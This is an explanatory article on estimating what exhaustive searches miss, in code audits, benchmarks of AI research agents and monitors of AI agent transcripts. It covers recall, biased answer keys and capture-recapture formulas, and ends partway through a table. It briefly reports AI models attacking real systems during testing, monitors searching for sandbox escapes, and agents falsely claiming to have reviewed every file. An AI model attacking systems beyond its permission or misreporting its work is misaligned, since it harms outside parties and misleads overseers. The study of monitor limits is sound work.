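# Estimating what an exhaustive search has missed, in AI agents and in the monitors that watch them

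## What is an error of omission, and why is it hard to measure?

An error of omission is a failure to find or report something that was there. Most tasks can succeed despite a few omissions. A traveller comparing flights, for example, does not need to see every flight. But some tasks succeed only if the searcher misses nothing.

In a security audit, the auditor reads a program's code for vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit, and a single missed one can undo the value of fifty repairs. In legal document review (called e-discovery when the documents are electronic), a party to a lawsuit has to hand over the documents that bear on the case. Software or junior staff sort through the pile, and a lawyer reads only what they pass on. The newest of these searches is the monitoring of AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line.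 A monitor is a model or program that reads the record of an agent's activity, its transcript, and flags what looks wrong. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic searched for tests in which its models had reached real systems on the internet. Its July review covered more than 141,000 transcripts, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The search later grew to 481 million transcripts and found four models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The scan alone cannot show whether it missed any others.

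### The half of the table that nobody fills in

Call each thing that the searcher wants to find an item. Everything in the searched material then falls into one of four cells.

| | Real item | Not a real item |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | found (true positive) | false alarm (false positive) |
| Not reported | miss (false negative) | rightly passed over (true negative) |

Recall is the share of all real items that the searcher found, which is the top left cell divided by the whole left column. Precision is the share of reported items that are real, which is the same cell divided by the top row. Prevalence is the share of everything searched that is a real item, which is the left column divided by the whole table. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI research agents that must return complete lists of answers, defines precision and recall in set notation. If S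 is the set of answers that the agent submits and G is the ground truth (the complete and correct list), then precision is |S ∩ G| / |S| and recall is |S ∩ G| / |G|. Outside a test, we can count S but we don't have G.

Suppose an auditor goes through 10,000 functions and reports 100 of them as flawed, and a second engineer checks the reports and confirms 80.

| | If 100 functions are flawed | If 1,000 functions are flawed |
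|---|---|---|
| Reported and real | 80 | 80 |
| Reported, not real | 20 | 20 |
| Real, not reported | 20 | 920 |
| Neither | 9,880 | 8,980 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Recall | 80% | 8% |

Everything the engineer can see is the same in both columns. Checking the reports more carefully would make the first two rows more accurate, but it would not help determine the split between the next two.

Chang and Zhang (2026) show in *Multi-Agent Screening* how uncertain recall is when the rejected items go unchecked. In their example, three AI reviewers pass 200 of 1,000 submitted papers to human experts, who accept 120. The other 800 could include anywhere from 0 to 800 acceptable papers, so recall lies between 13% (120/920) and 100%. More data of the same kind does not narrow this range. Agreement among the reviewers does not narrow it either, since models built alike can make the same mistake.

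Errors of omission are even harder to measure when cases are rare. Suppose the search found 4 cases and missed 36 others, each in a different transcript, among the 481 million transcripts. Fewer than one transcript in ten million would contain a missed case, so a spot check of a few thousand would almost certainly find none, even though recall was only 4 out of 40, or 10%.

Researchers get around this by building tests from known items. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, measured the recall of code-scanning tools on 265 known vulnerabilities. On 24 live software projects, they counted false alarms instead, because nobody knows what vulnerabilities those projects contain. Lists of known items also tend to be incomplete. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, ran their tool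 on 50 functions, each with one known vulnerability, and read the first finding in each report by hand. They judged 37 of the 50 findings to be real, including 14 flaws that were missing from their list.

In *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, Webster and Kemp (2013) observed that standard practice for systematic reviews of the scientific literature included no estimate of how many papers a search had accidentally missed. To show how much a single search can matter, they cited one from 1938 that rediscovered Alexander Fleming's papers on penicillin, after which the drug was developed.

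### What counts as one item, and what counts as finding it

Recall is the number of flaws found divided by the number that exist, so it depends on what counts as one flaw. Suppose a program has a faulty permission check shared by nine pages, plus three unrelated flaws that affect one page each. An auditor finds the faulty check and one of the other three. Counted by cause, the auditor has found two of four flaws, or 50%. Counted by affected page, the figure is ten of twelve, or 83%. Both figures are correct, but a developer planning repairs will want the first, and someone checking how many pages are still exposed will want the second.

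*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents as reviewers of code changes. It counted flaws separately if the software project had reported and fixed them separately, even if a single change introduced them all. Monitoring also requires deciding what counts as one item. The four in Anthropic's count are models, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Those attacks could count as one item or four, depending on who is counting and why.

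Duplicates are the simpler version of the problem. If a searcher describes the same item twice and nobody merges the entries, the tally rises even though nothing new was found. Liu and Böhme had only 8 duplicates among 310 findings, too few to matter much. Lists drawn from the open web are messier. Gupta and colleagues commonly saw agents enter one entity under two names.

The second choice is what counts as finding an item, and it can change the figure more than the first. Yang and colleagues credit an agent only if it explains what triggers the flaw, which operation becomes unsafe, and which security condition fails. In 68% of the misses, the agent had reported on a file that contained the flaw but argued for a different mechanism. Averaged over the eight models tested, recall is about 63% under this strict rule. Crediting agents for naming the right file would raise it to about 88%.

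They have a good argument for strictness. They also showed the agents versions of the same changes with the flaw already removed, and a rule based on location alone would have counted about three in four of those reviews as finding the flaw. The strict rule seems right for a code audit, because a developer with the wrong diagnosis may well fix the wrong thing. It is less obviously right for a monitor, because if a person reads every flagged transcript from beginning to end, a flag raised for a bad reason can still lead that person to the incident.

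Scoring can also introduce errors. Liu and Böhme's tool was credited with finding 39 of the 50 known vulnerabilities, a recall of 78%. But two of the 11 recorded misses were errors by the AI model that compared the tool's findings with the answers. Correcting those two errors would raise recall to 82%.

### Three points at which a searcher loses an item

A searcher may never reach the item: the file stays closed, or the transcript never comes up for review. It may reach the item and not recognise it. Or it may recognise the item and then leave it out of the report. Each step depends on the one before, so recall is a product of three conditional rates:

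recall = (share of items reached) × (share of reached items recognised) × (share of recognised items reported)

A searcher that reaches 800 of 1,000 real items (80%), recognises 560 of those (70%) and reports 504 of those (90%) has a recall of 50.4%, although no single step looks terrible. Recall can never exceed the lowest of the three rates, so it helps to find out which is lowest before trying to improve any of them. Here, perfect reporting would raise recall only to 56%, while perfect recognition would raise it to 72%.

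Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how much reaching a defect affects whether an agent reports it. They hid defects in sets of files, asked AI agents to review the files, and checked from the transcripts which lines each agent had read. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to see it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not.

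An agent can see a bug and fail to recognise it. In *SWEeper-Bench*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents working web applications, each with a real bug, and told them only which part of the product to examine. The agents reached the feature with the bug in 75.4% of attempts but identified the faulty behaviour in only 50.0%, so they missed the bug in about a third of the attempts that reached the feature. In some of these, the agent never performed the action that triggers the bug, while in others it saw the faulty behaviour. In one application, a project board that a user shares with a colleague never appears in the colleague's sidebar. All four agents that the researchers examined closely reached the empty sidebar. One moved on without comment, and another decided that the behaviour was intended because the program's existing tests did not expect the sidebar to change.

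Losses at the reporting step get less attention, perhaps because they look like clerical errors. In one of Liu and Böhme's cases, every step of the analysis was correct, but the finding was missing from the final report. *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (2026), a study of audits of the Linux kernel, has a failure category for supported findings that the agent omits or garbles in its output. Deliberate filtering can lose far more findings. When Liu and Böhme placed their tool inside a system where three other agents debate and filter its findings, the number of findings a human had to read for each known vulnerability fell from 7.9 to 2.8, but the number of known vulnerabilities found also fell, from 39 to 18.

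The boundaries between the steps are not always clear. Li and colleagues describe a memory leak in a file of more than 17,000 lines. Two coding agents opened the file and searched it for functions that allocate memory, but neither picked out the project's own allocation function, so their reasoning never got to the leak. The agents reached the leak if the unit is the file, but arguably not if it is the line of code. Anyone who quotes a rate for one of the steps therefore has to say which unit it refers to.

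### Why "finished" is not evidence

When a searcher declares the job complete, it tells us something about its effort, but recall depends on the items it missed, and it has no list of those. It may know which files it skipped and what it chose to leave out of the report, but it cannot know what it looked at and failed to recognise. The searcher gives the same report, "I found nothing more", whether nothing remains or a hundred items do. Gupta and colleagues describe the agent's difficulty as telling "I have not found it yet" apart from "it does not exist", with no outside signal that the search is over.

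AI agents' reports of how much they reviewed are also unreliable. In the file reviews studied by Smyth and colleagues, agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose the gap. The researchers chose demanding reviews, so the rates may be lower in easier work. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects. Agents that had opened every file still missed 32.4%, so an agent can truthfully report opening every file and still miss about a third of the defects.

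A search that finds nothing calls for the same caution. Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of its internal tests, looking for cases in which a model broke out of its sandbox, the walled-off environment meant to contain it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports no example of a model breaking through to outside resources, so the top left cell is zero. Recall is then undefined if no escapes happened and zero if any did.

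Asking a second AI model to review the finished report is only a limited help, because such models are better at checking what is in a report than at noticing what is missing. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, the best method caught just over a third of the notes that had an omission when its false-alarm rate was low enough to be usable.

An estimate of recall therefore needs evidence from outside the list of reported items, and there are four ways to get it. The first is to measure the overlap between two searchers who work separately. The fewer finds they have in common, the more items both have probably missed. The second is to plant known items in the material beforehand and count how many the searcher reports. The third is to measure coverage, or how much of the material the searcher examined, which limits how much it can have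 found. The fourth is to check a random sample of the unreported material by hand and scale up the number of real items in it to estimate the total missed.

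## How much do AI agents miss when the answer is known?

These four methods all work without an answer key. Benchmarks, the fixed tests researchers use to compare AI systems, come with a key, so anyone can count the misses. How much agents miss depends heavily on the task. When the answer was a short list of public facts, the best agents in one set of runs from August 2026 returned the whole list about three times in four. When the task is to find the bugs in an entire software project, even the best agents miss roughly four in five of the bugs on the key. That key was itself compiled by searching, though, and it omits a great many real bugs.

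### Lists with a known end

DeepSearchQA, the test by Gupta and colleagues that supplied the definitions of precision and recall above, has 900 prompts, many of which have lists as answers. One prompt is to list every country with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. Fixing the year and source keeps the list finite and unchanging. Three reviewers then tried to work out each answer without seeing the key. When a reviewer's answer differed from the key, the team decided whether the error was in the key, the reviewer's answer or the question, and dropped ambiguous questions.

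The main score is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is a poor measure of omissions. If a question has five right answers, an agent that names four of them and nothing else scores 0.89, and an agent that names all five plus a wrong one scores 0.91. The scores are nearly equal, but only the first agent missed anything. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sort the responses into four groups: exactly right, complete but with extra items, partly right, and entirely wrong.

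In the January 2026 results, Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent led with an F1 score of 82%, but its list was exactly right on only 66% of the prompts. On another 10%, the list was complete but included extra items. So it found every item on about 76% of the prompts and missed at least one on the other 24%. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, a close second, missed at least one item on 27%.

Scores have risen since. LLM Stats, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists Claude Opus 4.8 first with 0.931, presumably an F1 score, since the test ranks models mainly by F1. *DeepSearchQA search results on OpenRouter* (OpenRouter, 2026) gave credit only for complete lists without extras. Claude Opus 5 had the best result, in August 2026, with 574 complete lists out of 745, or 77%. The models in these runs could read only excerpts from search results, so an agent that opens whole pages would probably do better.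 But the questions are public, and a model may have seen some of the answers in training.

A score that counts only complete lists also depends on how long the lists are. An agent that finds each item 95% of the time, independently of the others, will complete a five-item list 77% of the time but a fifty-item list only 8% of the time.

### Stopping too soon

A list can leave out correct items or include wrong ones. Some agents add doubtful entries to avoid missing the last few items, as when a list of the planets includes Pluto. That may be the better mistake when missing an item has serious consequences and a person will check the extra entries anyway.

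Other agents stop early. Gupta and colleagues describe a question about the punctuality of American airports, on which GPT-5 Pro found an Excel file that seemed to hold all the data but stopped after replying that it could not open Excel files. Gemini Deep Research Agent found the same data, kept looking elsewhere and recovered part of the answer. OpenRouter gives an example in which an agent had to find the universities that appear in three different rankings. There are five, but the agent never ran a separate search for one of the rankings and named only Harvard and Yale. It reported 55% confidence, which gives readers some reason to suspect that the answer is incomplete.

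How much an agent is allowed to search makes a large difference. In OpenRouter's runs with one search provider, Claude Opus 5 completed 35% of the lists when limited to one turn, 58% with five turns and 77% with 25. Each fivefold increase added about 20 percentage points, and there is no sign that the gains end at 25 turns.

But repeating the same search eventually stops helping. In *Hunt Globally*, Vinogradov, Vinogradova and colleagues (2026) tested agents on finding drugs in development anywhere in the world, as an investor might before buying or licensing one. An answer key built by searching for answers to the question will contain too many of the items that this way of searching finds. To avoid this bias, they started with the answers. They collected drugs from local news sources in ten regions, favouring those with little coverage in English, and then wrote questions that each had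 one of these drugs as a correct answer. A question can have hundreds of correct answers, but its key holds only that one drug. Recall is the share of questions for which the agent's list includes the drug in the key.

Among general-purpose systems, recall ranged from 18% for GPT-5.2 to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Deep Think. The researchers' own product, Bioptic Agent, had the highest recall at 73%. But the test had only 22 questions, so its lead over Gemini is about two questions. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 52% to 87% for Bioptic Agent and 43% to 80% for Gemini.

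The researchers also ran two models in a loop, showing each model its list so far and asking only for new items. The F1 scores rose for a while, then levelled off well below Bioptic Agent's, even though Bioptic Agent searches with one of the same two models. A stripped-down Bioptic Agent, without the branching search plan or the separate searches in Chinese, kept pace with the full version for about five rounds and then levelled off too. By round ten it had made 50 search calls, compared with 20 for the full version.

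Someone watching one of the weaker versions would have seen the new finds dry up and might have concluded that the list was complete. In fact only that way of searching had run out. (The stripped-down version lost two features at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered more. Most of the drugs came from non-English news, which suggests that the Chinese searches helped.)

### Finding every bug in a repository

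A software project has no official list of its bugs, so *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) built a substitute from the bugs that maintainers later fixed. It took 20 open-source projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and examined the 13,254 changes that their maintainers made over the next 18 months. AI models picked out the changes that fixed bugs, separated the bugs from one another, and discarded any that had entered the code after the starting date. That left 2,457 bugs that were present on that date and that somebody later thought worth fixing.

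The agents then audited the January 2025 versions without access to the later history. An AI judge compared their reports with the key and counted a match if fixing the cause of one bug would also fix the other. The judge recognised about 98% of the matches that experts had confirmed.

| Model and set-up | Reports | Recall | Precision against the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, single session | 86 | 0.6% | 17.4% |
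| Claude Sonnet 5, files split up | 3,472 | 7.9% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, single session | 65 | 0.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, files split up, low effort | 2,027 | 5.3% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, files split up, medium effort | 2,774 | 7.6% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, files split up, highest effort | 6,636 | 17.3% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, files split up, low effort | 3,903 | 11.4% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, files split up, high effort | 8,285 | 20.8% | 6.7% |

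In the single sessions, an agent received a whole repository and a basic instruction to audit it. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, stopped after about three reports per repository, or 65 in total. The answer key has an average of 123 bugs per repository, so recall would have been under 3% even if every report had matched a different bug.

Paina and colleagues then split the files into 740 small batches, each with its own session. With a minimal prompt, this raised recall to between 5% and 6%. Adding a description of the project, the full text of the files and excerpts of related code raised it to just under 8%, about ten times the single-session figure. Most of the improvement therefore came from using a new session for each batch.

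Raising the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers, helped further. It did so almost entirely by producing more reports. Across the runs, the correlation between the number of reports and recall was 0.94. That is less surprising than it sounds, because two ways of counting the matches have to agree:

recall × bugs on the key ≈ precision × number of reports

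(The two sides are only roughly equal because several reports can match one bug.) If precision stays constant, recall has to rise with the number of reports. It is surprising that precision did stay constant, because if the agents had been close to exhausting the bugs they could find, the additional reports should have been noticeably worse than the first ones. Luna's were no worse, and Sol's were only slightly worse.

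The best run, by GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, cost $1,185 and still missed 79% of the bugs in the answer key. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was run on only five of the repositories to save money, and found 21.2% of the bugs there. The same Sol set-up found 24.0% in those five. Repeating the search helps somewhat, as five runs of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 together found 26.7% of the bugs in the key, compared with 15.9% for an average single run.

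### The answer key is an incomplete search too

Precision was 6.7%, but most of the other 93% of reports were not false alarms. Paina and colleagues drew 100 reports from each of nine models and asked a panel of AI judges to demonstrate each bug on input that a real user might supply. The panel confirmed 84% of the reports that matched nothing on the key. One of the researchers also graded 180 of the reports without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 93% of those where both reached a conclusion. For three of the models, the panel confirmed only 64% to 73% of the sampled reports.

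In the best run, about 555 of the agent's 8,285 reports matched the answer key, and the agent missed four-fifths of the bugs the maintainers had fixed. If 84% of the other 7,730 reports are real, the agent also found around 6,500 bugs that are not in the key, more than two and a half times as many as the key contains. More than nine-tenths of the bugs it found would then be ones the maintainers had not fixed. Some of the 6,500 may be duplicates, but there would have to be a lot of them to change the conclusion.

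The same thing happened on a small scale in Liu and Böhme's code-auditing test. This kind of answer key records what earlier searchers found and acted on. Here those searchers were the maintainers and their users, who also had limited time and attention.

The key also contains some wrong entries. An AI reviewer rejected 209 of the 2,457 bugs, in some cases because the code described was not faulty. When the researchers checked 100 entries by hand, they rejected 12 and the AI reviewer rejected 17, with only six rejections in common. Because of this disagreement, the researchers kept all the entries. This problem is minor compared with the omissions. If one entry in ten were wrong and no agent had matched any of those, correcting the key would raise the best run's recall from 20.8% to about 23%.

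How many more of the old bugs will the maintainers eventually fix? Paina and colleagues tried to answer this by modelling how the supply runs down. Their clock counts bug-fixing changes instead of days, so that a quiet month does not look like a shortage of bugs. Let F(x) be the share of the eventually fixed bugs that the maintainers have dealt with after x such changes. If a repository had N changes in the 18 months and has k bugs on the key, the estimated total is

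total = k / F(N)

If F(N) is one half, for example, the maintainers still have as many bugs to fix as they have fixed so far. Nobody can observe F(N) directly. The data show only how the rate of fixing changes within the 18 months, so the estimate depends on the shape of the curve used to extend them. The researchers tried three standard curves. As a check, they fitted each curve to the first half of the fixes and predicted how many bugs the maintainers would fix in the second half. The true number was 1,049.

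| Curve | Predicted for the second half | Total fixed within 5 years | Within 10 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 928 | 5,195 | 7,197 | 13,030 |
| Weibull | 957 | 5,326 | 7,471 | 15,089 |
| Lognormal | 1,008 | 5,884 | 9,389 | 747,859 |

The lognormal curve made the best prediction, within 4% of the truth, but it also implies an eventual total of about 750,000 bugs, or two for every three lines of code, which is absurd. All three curves fit the observed fixes reasonably well, yet their eventual totals differ by a factor of more than 50. Paina and colleagues rightly conclude that the data put no upper limit on the number of bugs, and they rely only on the five- and ten-year figures.

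Those figures show that precision against the key is nearly meaningless as an absolute number. A perfect bug finder that reported exactly the bugs maintainers will fix within five to ten years would have a precision of only 26% to 47% against the current key.

### When recall against a partial key carries over

Recall can be estimated from an incomplete key much more reliably than precision can. If the key is a random sample of all the real bugs, the share of the key that an agent finds is a fair estimate of the share it finds overall, just as a poll of a thousand voters can estimate how a country will vote. On that assumption, the best run, which found 20.8% of the key, would also have found about 20.8% of all the bugs in the 20 repositories. It found about 7,000 real bugs, so there would be about 34,000 in total.

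Without that assumption, recall could be anywhere from close to zero to 78%. The upper figure assumes that the key and the run's own finds together include every bug, which makes about 8,950 bugs, of which the run found 7,000. Recall would be close to zero if there were vast numbers of bugs that neither the maintainers nor the agent found.

Recall measured against a key depends on whether the items the searcher finds easily are also the ones likely to be on the key. Suppose a project has 1,000 bugs. Half are failures that a user would notice, and half are arithmetic errors that a user would not. An agent finds 10% of the noticeable failures and 60% of the arithmetic errors, so its true recall is 35%. Here is how it would score against three different keys of 100 bugs each.

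| Where the key came from | Noticeable bugs | Quiet bugs | Found by the agent | Recall against the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample | 50 | 50 | 5 + 30 | 35% |
| Complaints from users | 90 | 10 | 9 + 6 | 15% |
| An earlier search by a similar agent | 10 | 90 | 1 + 54 | 55% |

A key of 200 bugs with the same mix would give the same three answers. A larger key reduces random error but not the bias that comes from its mix of bugs.

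The general rule takes one line. Write p for the chance that the searcher finds a given item and q for the chance that the item is on the key. If the two events are independent for each individual item, then on average

recall against the key ≈ mean of p + covariance(p, q) / mean of q

The mean of p is the true recall. The second term is the error, which is zero when p and q are unrelated. The score is too high if items that are easy to find are more likely to be on the key, and too low if items that the searcher finds hard are more likely to be on it. The backwards construction in *Hunt Globally* was meant to avoid a score that is too high.

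Paina and colleagues argue that their key is biased towards the bugs maintainers care about. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons make up 18.5% of the agents' reports but 9.9% of the bugs on the key. Failures to handle a kind of input the code is supposed to accept make up 7.7% of the reports but 18.0% of the key. Bugs on the key are also more often visible only in a particular environment or to a person looking at the output. The researchers reason that if maintainers were merely short of time, the bugs they left unfixed would resemble the ones they fixed, but the agents' finds look different.

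This argument has a gap, because the agents' finds are not a random sample of the unfixed bugs either. Agents that are good at spotting arithmetic slips would show the same pattern against a random key. The same objection applies to the paper's finding that, within a given type of bug, repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlap with one another far more than with the maintainers' fixes (6.3 times as much for the median type). That would happen if some bugs were much easier for Luna than others. Still, maintainers probably do fix what users notice, since users are the ones who complain. In that case, the second row of the table above is the closest to PROBE, and the agents' recall over all real bugs is probably higher than their score.

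The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that the measured recall also holds for bugs that maintainers will fix in later years. If agents were better at finding the bugs that maintainers fix early, their recall would be lower on bugs fixed later. Paina and colleagues ordered each repository's bugs by when the maintainers fixed them, and compared the positions of the bugs each agent had found with 100,000 random reshufflings. The only hint of a preference was that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found slightly more of the early bugs, and this was not significant after correcting for the number of runs tested. The lack of a visible trend over eighteen months is decent evidence that recall will hold for bugs fixed in the next few years, but weaker evidence for the next ten.

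The test also checked for leaked answers, because a model whose training data included the earlier fixes should do better on those than on later ones. It can't rule out leaks for Muse Spark 1.3, GLM 5.3 Flash or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All three came out after the 18 months had ended and have no published training cut-off date, so their training data may include every fix on the answer key.

Even a fair answer key measures recall only for the projects it came from. Averaged over the runs, the agents found 3% of the known bugs in sqlglot, which translates between SQL dialects, and 41% of those in liquidjs, which fills in web page templates. Sqlglot supplies a fifth of the key, so leaving it out would raise every model's overall recall. A team using an agent on its own code could reasonably expect recall anywhere in that range, and would need evidence from that code to narrow it down.

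## Can the overlap between two searches show what both missed?

The figure of about 34,000 bugs in PROBE's 20 repositories came from comparing the maintainers' search with an AI agent's. The same calculation, called the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, works for any two searches of the same material, even if neither is an answer key. It is the simplest of the capture-recapture methods, which estimate a total from how much separate searches overlap.

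Suppose two auditors, A and B, examine the same program separately. A finds 40 flaws and B finds 30, with 20 on both lists, so together they have found 50. B found half of A's flaws. If B is as likely to find one of A's flaws as any other flaw, then B found about half of all the flaws. Since B found 30, the program has about 60 flaws, and both auditors missed about 10.

Write N for the unknown total, N_A and N_B for the lengths of the two lists, and N_AB for the number of items on both. Then

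B's recall ≈ N_AB / N_A

N = N_B / (B's recall) ≈ N_A × N_B / N_AB

Subtracting the items found (N_A + N_B − N_AB) leaves the number that both missed:

missed ≈ (N_A − N_AB) × (N_B − N_AB) / N_AB = 20 × 10 / 20 = 10

Starting from B's list gives the same total. A found 20 of B's 30 flaws, so A's recall is about 67%, and 40 / 0.67 is 60. Together, the two auditors found 50 of the estimated 60 flaws, a combined recall of 83%.

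According to Webster and Kemp, Petersen devised the method in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark, and Lincoln arrived at it independently in 1930 while counting waterfowl. A biologist catches some animals, marks them, releases them, and later makes a second catch. The marked share of the second catch estimates the marked share of the whole population. In an audit, an item counts as marked if it is on A's list.

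The mathematician George Pólya gave a version for proofreading in the 1970s. Suppose a text has e errors and two independent proofreaders catch each one with probabilities p and q. The first will find about a = pe errors, the second will find about b = qe, and both will find about c = pqe of the same errors. In ab/c, p and q cancel out, which leaves an estimate of e that doesn't require knowing how good the proofreaders are.

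Pólya offered no theorem about how accurate this is. Klazar (2026), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, proved one. If the proofreaders are independent and each has a fixed chance of catching any error, the probability of being wrong by more than a given percentage shrinks exponentially as the number of errors grows. The bound is very cautious, though. For proofreaders as good as A and B, it promises an estimate within 20% of the truth, 95% of the time, only when the text has about 22,000 errors. The usual large-sample approximation is more encouraging:

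standard deviation of the estimate ≈ √(N × (1 − p)(1 − q) / pq)

By this formula, about 50 errors are enough for the same accuracy, and the standard deviation for A and B is about 5.5 flaws.

### What has to be true

The estimate needs a fixed set of items, correct matching between the lists, no false items on either list, and searchers who work independently. The table below starts from A and B's results and breaks these conditions one at a time. In every row, the two auditors actually missed 10 flaws.

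| What goes wrong | A's list | B's list | Shared | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Developers repair 10 of A's flaws before B starts | 40 | 25 | 15 | 17 |
| Nobody notices that 5 of the shared flaws are the same | 40 | 30 | 15 | 25 |
| A also reports 10 false alarms, and B reports 6 | 50 | 36 | 20 | 24 |
| B sees A's list and picks up 6 more flaws from it | 40 | 36 | 26 | 5 |

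The second auditor's independence is easy to lose by accident, for example if both auditors work from the same ticket system. Matching the two lists takes more work, because two people or two AI agents may describe one flaw differently or place it in different files. The lists must also use the same definition of one item. If A reports a faulty permission check once and B reports each of the nine pages that use it, someone has to merge B's nine entries before counting.

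A fifth condition is that every item is equally likely to be found. Webster and Kemp assume this, but it only needs to hold in one of the two searches. Suppose 40 of the 60 flaws are obvious and 20 are subtle. A finds 36 of the obvious ones and only 4 of the subtle ones, while B finds half of each kind. The overlap is 18 + 2 = 20, and the estimate is still 60. But if B is also better at obvious flaws, and finds 28 of those and 2 subtle ones, the overlap rises to about 26 and the estimate falls to about 47.

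An auditor can meet this condition by choosing files at random and checking them so carefully that easy and hard flaws are equally likely to be found. But most second searches use methods similar to the first and tend to find the same easy items.

The estimate can also be too high if the searchers have different specialities and so find few of the same bugs, as when one auditor knows cryptography and another knows web pages. A similar difference probably inflates the figure of 34,000 bugs, since the maintainers and the AI agents tended to find different kinds.

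### How much luck is in the overlap

Even when every condition holds, the overlap varies by chance. If there are 60 flaws and A and B find 40 and 30 of them at random, they will share exactly 20 about 22% of the time. The same overlap occurs about 7% of the time if there are 70 flaws, and about 0.3% of the time if there are only 50. An overlap of 20 therefore fits a total of 70 much better than 50, and the uncertainty is lopsided, with a long tail towards larger totals.

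There are two common refinements. In 1951, Chapman proposed a correction for small samples:

N ≈ (N_A + 1)(N_B + 1) / (N_AB + 1) − 1

For A and B this gives 59.5 flaws, or 9.5 missed. It also gives a finite answer when the overlap is zero, where the original formula divides by zero.

Webster and Kemp took a Bayesian approach. They treat all totals as equally plausible at the outset, weight each by how well it explains the data, and take the average. If each searcher stops at a number of finds chosen in advance, the average number missed is

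(N_A − N_AB + 1)(N_B − N_AB + 1) / (N_AB − 2) = 21 × 11 / 18 = 12.8

with a standard deviation of 6.9. Ecologists often work this way, because they only need to catch enough animals for an estimate. An auditor tries to find everything, and then the number of finds is itself evidence about the total. If there were 10,000 flaws, it would be surprising for a thorough search to turn up only 40. For searches of this kind, the denominator becomes N_AB, and the average falls to 11.6 with a standard deviation of 6.2. (This version is a close approximation when the searchers have found many items.)

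Both averages are higher than Chapman's figure because they take account of the small chance that the total is very large. Chapman's formula is close to the single most probable total, as Webster and Kemp show. The average seems the better choice if each missed flaw adds to the expected damage. But with a standard deviation of about 6, the choice between 9.5, 10 and 11.6 hardly matters.

It matters more as the overlap shrinks. Here A still finds 40 flaws and B still finds 30, but the number that both find changes. The last two columns use Webster and Kemp's formulas for exhaustive searches.

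| Shared | Missed (Lincoln-Petersen) | Missed (Chapman) | Missed (Webster and Kemp) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 9.5 | 11.6 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 60 | 55 | 65 | 30 |
| 5 | 175 | 146 | 187 | 109 |
| 2 | 532 | 355 | 566 | 599 |
| 1 | 1,131 | 566 | 1,200 | undefined |
| 0 | infinite | 1,200 | undefined | undefined |

All three estimates divide by the overlap or something close to it, so when the overlap is small, a single match has a large effect. Going from two shared flaws to one doubles the Lincoln-Petersen total from 600 to 1,200. If the true total is 600, A and B will share two flaws on average, but about one time in eight they will share none.

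The estimate can be very imprecise when searchers have low recall, as did the AI agents that looked for bugs in whole repositories. If two independent agents each find 20% of 1,000 bugs, they will share about 40, and the standard deviation of the estimated total is about 130. If they each find only 5%, they will share two or three, and the standard deviation is about 600.

Webster and Kemp give a real example from epidemiology in which two lists, of 344 and 120 entries, had only 4 in common. Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of 8,348, and Webster and Kemp's gives 10,434, with a standard deviation of 5,890. The estimate was much more precise for a medical review in which two researchers looked for relevant papers among just over 8,000. One found 177 and the other 265, with 171 in common, making 271 between them. Webster and Kemp estimate that they missed about 4, with a standard deviation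 of 2.5. This estimate still depends on there being no group of relevant papers that both researchers found hard to recognise.

### More than two searchers

Two lists aren't enough to tell whether some items are harder to find than others, because comparing them gives only three numbers: how many items both searchers found, and how many each found alone. With more searchers, the record of who found each item can show this. If items differ in difficulty, more of them will appear on nearly every list, and more on only one, than if all were equally hard to find.

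*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compares four models from biology. In the simplest, every searcher has the same chance of finding every item. The second, which the Lincoln-Petersen estimate assumes, lets searchers differ in skill. The third lets items differ in difficulty but treats all searchers alike. The fourth allows both differences, and multiplies the searcher's skill by the ease of the item to get the chance of a find. None allows for specialists, because even in the fourth model a better searcher is better at finding every item.

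Each model needs a formula to turn the lists into an estimate. When some items are harder to find than others, the best-known formulas are the jackknife and Chao's estimator. For example, suppose three more auditors examine the same program as A and B, and the five have now found 55 flaws between them.

| Number of auditors who found the flaw | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of flaws | 12 | 14 | 14 | 10 | 5 |

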